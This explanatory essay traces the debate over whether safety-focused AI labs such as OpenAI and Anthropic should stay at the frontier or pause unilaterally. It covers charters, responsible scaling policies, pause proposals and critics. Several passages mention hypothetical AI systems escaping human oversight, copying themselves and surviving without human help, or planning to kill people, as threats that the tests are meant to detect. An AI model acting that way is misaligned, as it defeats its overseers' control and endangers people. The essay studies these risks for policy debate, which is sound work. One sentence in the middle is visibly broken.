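# Should safety-focused AI labs stay at the frontier or hold back on their own?

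## The founding argument for building at the frontier, 2015 to early 2023

People who believed that advanced artificial intelligence could end in catastrophe founded several of the companies that now build it. OpenAI began in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and the founders of both gave the danger as a reason to take part. Their defense, known as the replacement argument, is that if a careful company stopped, less careful ones would take its place, so stopping would make nobody safer. Critics answer that the careful companies have mostly added competitors to a race. The dispute is over whether unilateral restraint would lower the risk, change nothing or make things worse. Restraint is unilateral when one developer slows down, pauses or withholds a model with no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

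The frontier means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the few companies, or "labs", able to train them. A lab trains a very large neural network on enormous amounts of data, refines it until it is useful, tests it and sells access to it. Sales and investors pay for the next model. A safety-focused lab says that reducing catastrophic risk is a main reason it exists, though whether any lab deserves the name is part of the dispute.

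The catastrophic risks described in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) include models that help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight. Some researchers expect human extinction. Alignment means getting an AI system to reliably do what people want, even when it is more capable than they are. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) illustrates why this is difficult with the example of chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's.

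A lead at the frontier can vanish in months or less, because rivals buy similar chips, read much of the same research and hire one another's staff. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched it on one broad index of capabilities the same month (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). This is why Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called slowing AI a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*), meaning that everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each party thinks it would do better by defecting. That is a good reason to want a coordinated slowdown, in which developers or states slow together on terms they can check, but it doesn't settle what a single lab should do in the meantime.

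### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI started as a non-profit. Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organization, described OpenAI's mission as building safe AI and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. OpenAI's founders had stressed broad distribution of the technology at the launch. Open Philanthropy had doubts about that emphasis because it might matter more for institutions to keep some breakthroughs secure.

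OpenAI's 2018 Charter argued that the company had to be on the cutting edge of AI to influence how artificial general intelligence (AGI) affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than humans.

The Charter also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI's leaders worried that the last stretch before AGI would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

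This promise is narrower than it sounds. OpenAI decides which rivals count as value-aligned, and the Charter names no outside party who could overrule it. The Charter also doesn't specify who estimates the odds, and it calls the two-year condition only "typical". If the two companies could not agree on terms, OpenAI could go on competing. Two evenly matched labs could each conclude that the clause did not yet apply. Most importantly, the promise covers only a *careful* leader. OpenAI stayed free to race a careless one, which is the kind of rival the replacement argument is about.

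OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause. In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited it, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. The clause's status is now unclear. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but *Our principles*, by its chief executive, Altman (2026), sets out five principles that don't include the promise. Altman wrote instead that he expects periods when the company must work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before it goes further. That could be read as a more general commitment to slow down jointly, but it doesn't specify a trigger or require OpenAI to yield. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. Altman did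 not repeal the clause or explain its absence, although the document promises openness about changes of principle. OpenAI's (2026) policy agenda, published that June, named the five new principles as the guide to its work.

### A seat on the board

The clearest attempt to buy influence over a frontier lab from the inside came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director.

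Open Philanthropy said openly that it expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and only secondarily from what OpenAI did with the money. It applied the founding argument to its funding, reasoning that if transformative AI came within twenty years, a lab that advanced the state of the art would probably have far more influence over events than organizations that worked only on risk. The two organizations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic.

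It is hard to say what the board seat achieved. Karnofsky was one of four directors that OpenAI listed in early 2018, so he was on the board when the Charter appeared that April, but no public evidence ties him to its stop-and-assist clause. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, one participant wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and pressed the other leaders to think about them, but added that influence on a board is hard to demonstrate. There is little public evidence that the partnership met the stricter test Open Philanthropy had set itself in 2017, which was whether the partnership made concrete differences to what OpenAI did.

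### Anthropic's case in four premises

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic. The company explained its reasons at length in *Core views on AI safety* in March 2023, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, restated them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The argument, drawn from both texts, has four premises.

1. Powerful AI is coming anyway. Anthropic pointed to the computation that goes into the largest models, which had been growing tenfold a year, and to "scaling laws", the finding that models improve predictably with more computation and data. Some supposed walls, such as logical reasoning, had already fallen. Training still cost far less than the Hubble telescope, so developers had plenty of room to spend more.

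2. A careful builder is better than a careless one. Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with fixed odds of disaster. In his view the odds depend on how developers train and test a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

3. Safety research needs frontier models. Some of the worst problems may arise only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how their methods change with scale. And if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on large models could prove it.

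4. A leading lab shapes norms and law. Other companies can adopt its published safety methods and feel pressure to match its practices, and its disclosures help the public and governments to oversee the industry.

Amodei concludes that Anthropic can make the total risk from AI lower than if the company did not exist. He calls the mechanism in the fourth premise a "Race to the Top", and says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His best example is hiring. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He reports that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

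In the same essay, Amodei concedes that although the Race to the Top works better for the company in front, "being ahead also accelerates the field." He still thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy. He also proposes laws and voluntary steps for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

Anthropic's commitment to building was conditional. Its 2023 essay describes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, according to how hard alignment proves to be. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic would gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that institutions could prevent dangerous development. In a nearly pessimistic scenario, it might support a halt while safety research caught up. The company said it should act as though it might be in such a scenario until it had enough evidence to the contrary.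 It planned to make public commitments tying more capable models to safety standards, and these became its responsible scaling policy.

### Where the objections land

The need for frontier models (premise 3) supports being *near* the front. Anthropic's stated fear was that careful researchers would be stuck with systems far behind, and a lab can avoid that without leading. The premise also doesn't require early release. Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. Only the hope of shaping norms and law (premise 4) favors being first, and Amodei himself says that a follower has some influence too.

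In his notes on *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak made two complaints about the 2023 essay, one of them about premise 2, the careful builder. He argues that founders, funders and employees all face enormous incentives to speed up, and that a company that says it will resist them should tell readers how.

the stronger complaint, and the departures of safety staff from OpenAI in later years gave it more weight. His other complaint concerns premise 4, the shaping of norms: the essay has nothing on why rival labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's hiring story is a reply of sorts. It describes a plausible mechanism, but it comes from the head of the company and has no count of the practices that rivals copied or of how long they kept them.

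Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disputes that the conclusion follows from the premises. In the replacement argument, the alternative to building is leaving the field for good. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a pause in which a lab stops its capabilities work, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if no one follows. The lab may lose ground while it waits, but it can come back, so it has not permanently given up its place.

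Another objection would hold even if all four premises were true. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who help build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue, and that the burden of proof is on them.

### Did the careful labs speed up the race?

Besides premise 1, that powerful AI is coming anyway, the argument relies on an unstated assumption that it would arrive at roughly the same time without the lab. If the lab's own work brings the date forward, safety researchers lose time they needed, and the lab's care has to make up for that loss.

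The charge covers DeepMind as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. By 2017 Open Philanthropy regarded DeepMind and OpenAI as the two organizations that best combined an explicit aim of transformative AI with leading research and top talent. The most telling evidence on talent is Anthropic's own account that members of its founding team developed the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the effort to train GPT-3, "arguably the first modern 'large' language model". Those results gave every developer with money a reason to spend it on bigger models. Other researchers might have reached them a year or three years later, but there is no way to know.

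OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within about ten weeks, Microsoft had announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and Google had announced a rival chatbot, Bard. Anthropic had held Claude back, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Supporters of building at the frontier can point out that, as the replacement argument predicts, Anthropic's restraint did not keep chatbots off the market. Critics can point out that OpenAI, which moved first and set off the rush that followed, was also founded on worries about safety.

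Even for a single grant, like the one to OpenAI in 2017, it is hard to establish what would have happened without the money. In the forum discussion, a participant who had reread messages from the time and talked with Karnofsky put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". The participant thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised its next round sooner or that other funders would have given more. A skeptic replied with a model in which research is like drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of a spectacular result. On those invented numbers, $30 million buys thirty draws, which give a lab with no other money a 26% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰). For a lab that can already pay for a thousand draws, the extra thirty raise the chance by about one in a hundred thousand. OpenAI's original backers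 had pledged up to $1 billion, so whether the grant looks important or trivial depends on how much of that pledge was available. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI lab, rejected the model altogether, because investors there had paid for a good story and small milestones.

So the size of the effect is unknown. Its direction is much less doubtful, and Amodei now concedes it for any lab that leads.

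### What "AGI Ruin" does and does not support

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks the labs should not be building AGI at all, makes the bleakest version of the replacement argument. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on AI risk for over two decades. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. In point 4, he argues that humanity cannot simply decide not to build it, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. Two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, he writes, five others will be able to. If all the powerful developers held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless both hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. In point 26, he applies this to one cautious lab, arguing that if DeepMind looked inside its system, saw that it was planning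 to kill people and refused to run it, Facebook's AI researchers would destroy the world two years later.

A lab could quote all this in its own defense, but Yudkowsky does not conclude that careful labs should race. He argues that developers, besides working against a deadline, must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a misaligned system above a certain level of capability would leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake. He thinks researchers are not on course to manage this, so a careful lab that arrived first would have a system it could not safely run. He accepts most of premise 1 but rejects premise 2, because care does not help without a working method. He also undercuts premise 3 by arguing that many of the lethal problems will not show up in systems weak enough to study safely. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares makes no exception for careful builders,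 and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) revisited the book in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*.

Yudkowsky did describe what a developer would have to do with a lead. While few developers have AGI, one of them must use an aligned system for a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous system. His example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train AI. He does not advocate this, and says it slightly overestimates the power required. Any system that powerful is dangerous if misaligned, and he denies that a weaker, safer act would be enough.

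The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects run, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. But he denies that the first lab to build AGI must therefore shut the others down by force. If a lab is known to intend this, its rivals have reason to fear sabotage, so they hurry and take more risks. Inside the lab, staff come to distrust outsiders and then each other, and whoever gets the powerful system first feels pressure to use it quickly. Critch wants labs to show surprising capabilities to influential outsiders early, so that others can help regulate. He was relieved that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act view.

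Some commenters replied that people who favor pivotal acts have considered regulation but expect persuasion to fail. As one put it, "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Critch answered in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that many smaller acts by many institutions could together produce the same change of course, which would require more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

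MIRI now focuses on the exception in Yudkowsky's point 4, a worldwide stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would begin with the United States and China. Under the main terms in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the parties would ban any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor runs above 10²². GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵, over ten times the ceiling. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored facilities. The treaty would also restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train, and it would permit sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone who tried to build superintelligence.

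Amodei calls a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The draft treaty most directly addresses the worry about authoritarian states, because it would bind China from the start and require approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site for monitored runs. MIRI concedes that governments will not go straight to such a treaty. It proposes starting with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then moving to shared information, tests of verification and binding limits.

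## Promises to pause if risks outrun safeguards, 2023

In the same month that Anthropic published its case for building at the frontier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, released an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Under the proposal, the pause would be public and verifiable and include all the key actors, and governments would impose one if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for outsiders to audit. More than 31,000 people signed. No leading lab paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced a new AI company, xAI, that July.

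"Pause Giant AI Experiments," the open letter of March 2023, called for all labs to pause together, so a company could agree with it and keep training because the other key actors were training too. That September, Anthropic promised to pause if its own models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other labs did. This commitment is a conditional pause, and the document containing it is a responsible scaling policy, or RSP.

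### Anthropic's first policy, step by step

Anthropic (2023) limited the policy to catastrophes, which it defined as cases where an AI model directly causes thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covers systems that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its own Claude 2 at ASL-2. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic did not yet define ASL-4, but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

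For biological weapons, the threshold is whether a new model gives substantially more help than search engines and textbooks do. Anthropic would test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computation. It would disregard the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because someone who stole the model could remove that tendency with a little extra training.

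Anthropic designed the tests to trigger a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin. A model that fell just below the warning level on one test could reach at most four times that compute by the next, which left some margin if Anthropic had estimated the sixfold gap correctly.

If the test detected a dangerous capability, Anthropic could continue training only if its security was strong enough that terrorists and criminals were unlikely to steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and even a state could not steal them cheaply. Before anyone could use the model, experts also had to spend dozens of hours trying to get serious help with a weapon from it, and fail.

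If Anthropic lacked the required security, it would stop training and check whether the alarm was false. If it was, the company would write better tests, update the policy and resume training. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed, and if the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and stressed that it was adopting the policy unilaterally.

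In a footnote to the policy that addresses the replacement argument, Anthropic said it would judge each model's danger as if other companies' language models did not exist, so a rival's equally dangerous product would be no excuse. It said this was to avoid a "race to the bottom".

The weak point in the bioweapons example is that the test did not exist yet, as Anthropic was still developing it with outside biologists. Its autonomy tests were further along, though Anthropic called them placeholders too. They had five sample tasks, such as writing a simple computer worm, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. One success in ten tries counted as passing a task, and passing half the tasks would trigger a warning.

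Anthropic's board could also change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, provided Anthropic published the change first. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic said it could imagine substantially loosening the restrictions in consultation with governments.

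The testing group ARC Evals, later renamed METR, had developed the general idea and advised Anthropic. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) contains a broader competitor clause for cases where cautious developers slow down and incautious ones do not. A developer that had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation, might in some scenarios keep scaling because its rivals were too dangerous. It would have to tell its staff, board and the government that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe.

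### What the policy's designers thought of stopping

METR credits much of the design to Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who by then ran ARC Evals' parent organization. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) argued that developers were not prepared to work with very powerful systems and would have to pause at some point unless protective measures improved. He thought pausing at once would be the safest course in an ideal world, but he judged the risk at the time low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good enough plan for detecting and reacting to rising risk.

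Christiano thought a promise to halt was worth something only if outsiders could check it, which requires the developer to state publicly which test results would make it stop and what it would need before resuming. He liked Anthropic's concrete thresholds and thought it well over 90% likely that its ASL-3 test would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. But he considered the tests extremely rough and noted that nobody had worked out how outsiders would audit the security. He also would have preferred independent oversight of changes, which the company's own board approved.

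Christiano thought even very good policies would not be enough, because some developers would never adopt one and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He guessed that a very good responsible scaling policy might cut the risk tenfold. One reader of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called that figure "wild", arguing that much of the uncertainty is about how hard the underlying problem is, which no policy changes. Christiano accepted that a company causing a 1% risk of extinction could hardly be called responsible.

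He thought a global, lasting and enforced pause, covering chip production as well as training, would reduce risk significantly further. He did not expect governments to agree to one without much clearer evidence of danger, and did not want it to be the only option. He was much less sure about a pause in the West alone that left chip production running. Development might move to countries with laxer rules, and when the pause ended, developers with more hardware might catch up very quickly.

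Karnofsky (2023) went further in *We're Not Ready*. By then he had left OpenAI's board and married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and he disclosed a financial interest in both companies through her. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers built advanced AI soon and on something like the current path. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now, stopping work on general capabilities, the most useful chips and better algorithms. It might stay paused, or alternate between short pauses and small steps forward, for decades.

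Karnofsky worried that asking for a full pause would produce only a "partial pause". A ban on large training runs alone would leave chips and algorithms improving, and progress after the ban could be "extraordinarily fast". An unenforced ban would take the people most worried about the risks out of AI development and leave it to the least worried. He thought an American law against training runs beyond the current frontier would probably be good even without foreign enforcement, but that an executive order the next president could cancel would be bad. He backed RSPs because people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree that *some* test result ought to stop a lab.

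Two of the people who did most to promote responsible scaling policies (RSPs), the labs' alternative to a pause, thought an enforced global pause would be safer. Their case for RSPs rested on a political judgment about what they could get and whether it would make stronger measures more likely.

### The objections to conditional pauses

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger (2023), an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should try to get that condition written into an RSP. He argued that labs would agree more easily to give up hypothetical future models than present ones, and that once most labs had signed up, governments could require the rest to follow.

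Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute replied under Hubinger's post that a company which pauses until it believes things are safe faces the same competitive pressure that drives scaling. That pressure discourages the company from pausing and, once it has paused, encourages it to resume as early as possible. Aguirre wanted developers to prove safety to outsiders before continuing, and he did not want anyone to presume that a pause would be temporary. Hubinger had already asked for external auditors and for governments to make the policies mandatory, which addressed the problem in the long run but not during the years when the policies were voluntary.

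*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), by the AI standards specialist Simeon Campos, was the most technical attack. In other dangerous industries, a company first states how much risk is acceptable and then shows that it is below that level. American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to keep core damage below one expected event in 10,000 years. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, without specifying whether that meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand. Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and reported answers above 1% and as high as 5%. These answers came from people around him, so they are weak evidence about the true risk, but they show how wide a range of risk the word "unlikely" could cover.

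Hubinger replied that he agreed the policies were insufficient, and that the real disagreement was over whether adopting them early made stronger regulation easier. He expected many more chances to pass AI laws as the technology grew in economic importance. Campos thought there was too little time for that, and that policymakers couldn't tell an ambitious RSP from a weak one.

Campos also attacked METR's competitor clause, which he called the "white knight clause". He objected that it lets a company race because it is good and its rivals are bad, when no company thinks it is the bad one. He was glad that Anthropic had adopted only a weaker version. But PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that in 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause because of what less careful rivals would do while it paused.

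Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, rejects building a system and then testing it. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she compared this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake just before the edge, when nobody knows where the edge is. Anthropic's answer is the sixfold buffer, which is only as reliable as the tests. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the tests could be reliable enough, because people keep finding new ways to get more out of an existing model. Hubinger admitted that he had overstated his confidence in such tests. He suggested that labs keep their largest models mostly in-house, where this problem matters less.

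The angriest critics were Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. They accused people in AI safety of lying by publicly endorsing responsible scaling policies (RSPs) while privately believing that all progress toward AGI should stop. They also wrote that labs were using Christiano's policies to "safety-wash" scaling. They said Dario Amodei had used the RSP to present a moratorium as the extreme option, and that companies were repeating this framing to politicians. A commenter objected that campaigning for a $15 minimum wage while wanting $20 isn't lying, as long as you don't hide that you want $20.

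That seems right, and it is also why the attack did some good. Karnofsky published his views on pausing because people had been telling him he should. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, the version of METR's text on the Effective Altruism Forum, described RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing catastrophic risk. In late October METR edited its own page after readers complained, and the page now has a warning near the top that voluntary commitments will be insufficient.

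### The AI Pause Debate

A month earlier, the same forum, where many people who work on AI risk post, had held a week-long debate on pausing. The participants argued mostly about governments. The policy researcher David Manheim wanted a multilateral agreement among countries and international companies. Bensinger (2023) agreed in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* and thought a pause on large training runs was needed. Elmore wanted an indefinite global pause, ideally under a treaty like the one on nuclear weapons. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, thought that enforcing such a pause might take something close to a world government, and that the pause could do lasting harm. In his summary of the week, the blogger Scott Alexander also described a "surgical" pause, timed for when stopping would do the most good. Elmore thinks nobody can pick that moment, and that the idea helps people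 who want to delay safety measures.

Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at the open-source group EleutherAI, argued that a pause would backfire. Alignment researchers learn by trial and error on the strongest models, so a pause would deprive them of their best evidence. It would not cover every country, so less careful developers would continue. Chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so capabilities would jump when it ended, and society would have less time to adapt than without a pause. She thought a pause strict enough to avoid these problems would require an alarming amount of surveillance.

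Her opponents replied to each of these points. Karnofsky thought the models of 2023 could already teach researchers a huge amount about alignment. Manheim and Bensinger wanted an international agreement because AI development would move elsewhere if only one country paused. On the jump in capabilities, Elmore expected a ban on frontier training to shrink the demand for chips, and a commenter on Christiano's post cited a study by the research group AI Impacts that had found no historical precedent for such a jump. That finding is weak evidence, since few technologies have ever been paused in this way. Karnofsky's idea of letting capabilities rise in small steps, with further pauses between them, is a better reply. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, disputed the need for heavy enforcement. He thought public stigma could shut down an industry of a few thousand people, much as moral campaigns had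 ended other practices.

Belrose and Christiano used "unilateral pause" to mean a pause by one country or a group of countries, not by a single lab. In 2023 almost all the leading labs were American or British, so a Western pause would have stopped them together, and foreign developers would have had a long way to catch up. A lab that stops alone has rivals only a few months behind, so the objection that others would take its place is much stronger. But the worry about a later jump in capabilities almost disappears, because the other labs keep using the chips. The possibility that one lab's halt would itself move other people to act played little part in the 2023 debate. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* took up that possibility in 2026.

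### Critics who reject the shared premise

Some of the best-known scholars of AI ethics reject the assumption, shared by labs and pause campaigners, that the prospect of a future catastrophe should drive AI policy. The Future of Life Institute's letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. Within days, the four publicly objected to the letter. They thought its talk of powerful digital minds was the kind of hype they had been warning about. In their view, the harms come from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power. They argued that warnings of an apocalypse make the products look more impressive and let the people who build them pose as humanity's protectors.

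Anthropic's policy partly supports this critique. It covers only large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, so a company could comply fully and still do everything on Gebru and Bender's list. Anthropic says the policy complements its separate work on misinformation, bias and privacy. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice jointly called for laws against both present harms and emerging threats.

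The claim that talk of catastrophe *distracts* people is easier to test. It would gain support if lawmakers dropped rules on discrimination or labor after hearing extinction warnings. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less worried about its immediate harms. But the participants were members of the public, not the lawmakers whom companies lobby, so the results do not refute the critique of the labs' motives.

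Other critics think the warnings are a way to keep competitors out. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He predicted that a few companies would end up controlling AI. That June, the investor Marc Andreessen had used terms from Prohibition to distinguish "Baptists", who sincerely believe that AI must be restricted, from "bootleggers", who profit when it is. Both men had interests of their own, since Meta gave away its models' weights and Andreessen sat on Meta's board and invested in AI start-ups.

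The charge has some basis in the first RSP. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model might be unable to pass its safety tests if the developer released the weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards. A law modeled on the policy could therefore end open release of the strongest models, whatever anyone's motives. Hubinger answered that open release would stay legal below a capability threshold, so developers of weaker models would lose nothing. Some pause supporters also worry about capture. A participant in the forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* warned that a badly chosen coalition could entrench the four biggest AI companies and their partners. A commenter on Christiano's post feared that RSPs would become law and let those companies keep scaling without accountability.

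David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, revived the accusation in October 2025, saying that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Anthropic pointed out that it had supported a California law, SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which safety rules crush start-ups. Sacks used the same phrase for the pacing laws that Amodei proposed in November 2026, as Axios reported the next month in *AI leaders beg*. Those laws would bind frontier labs, including Anthropic. They could still favor Anthropic if they slowed its closest rivals more than Anthropic, which depends on details Congress has not settled.

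## The promises under competitive pressure, 2024 to mid-2026

Anthropic's 2023 policy set out what the company would do if its models became too dangerous. Many people in AI safety thought Anthropic had also made a broader promise not to push the frontier forward at all.

### The promise people remember

Anthropic's published position was weaker than that. In its March 2023 essay, the company wrote that it generally kept its capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." Anthropic was stating what it wanted and did not promise that Claude would never be the best model on the market. It also argued in the same essay that safety researchers need frontier models.

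In private, people at Anthropic seem to have gone further. Ruben Bloom, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recalled employees telling him in 2022 that he could worry less because "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier". Mowshowitz collected this and similar recollections in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and had been under the same impression himself. LessWrong users also reported that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had understood from Amodei that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch.

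In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version beat its peers, including GPT-4, on most common benchmarks. A defender could still say that a small lead over a year-old model was not a *meaningful* advance. That defense no longer holds. Mowshowitz considered Anthropic's models "very clearly the frontier" by early 2026. In October Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read its core business plan as using AI to improve AI, with a warning that the company would otherwise lose to its rivals.

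Anthropic broke no published promise about not pushing the frontier, but it probably benefited from an unpublished one. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, thinks talk of not pushing the frontier did more than the responsible scaling policy to recruit people worried about safety. Mowshowitz complains that the company must have known people were choosing jobs and giving support because they believed it would not push the frontier, and did not correct them. Oliver Habryka, another critic, concedes that most of the evidence is private. Outsiders can't say what the terms were, so nobody could have held Anthropic to them.

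### OpenAI and influence from inside

OpenAI's non-profit board had the formal power to remove the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, four of its six directors used that power to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The four included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Helen Toner, formerly of Open Philanthropy, who had joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned in under a week, and Toner, Sutskever and a third director left the board.

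Reuters reported that during those days the directors asked Amodei to run OpenAI and merge it with Anthropic, and that he declined. This is the closest the two labs have come to joining forces, a possibility covered by a clause in OpenAI's Charter, but there is no sign that the directors were acting on that clause.

Whether safety caused the dismissal is disputed. A law firm's review for the new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The two had also clashed over a paper she co-wrote, which praised Anthropic for delaying Claude and contrasted this with the launch of ChatGPT. The episode is therefore a poor test of what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous model. It does show that a board's power to fire a chief executive is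 weak when the staff can leave together and an investor is ready to hire them. A board trying to halt a profitable model would face the same problem.

The promise of computing power is easier to test because it specified an amount. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got it and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and went to Anthropic. If Fortune's account is right, two of the most senior safety people in the industry could not get their own employer to keep a public pledge for even a year.

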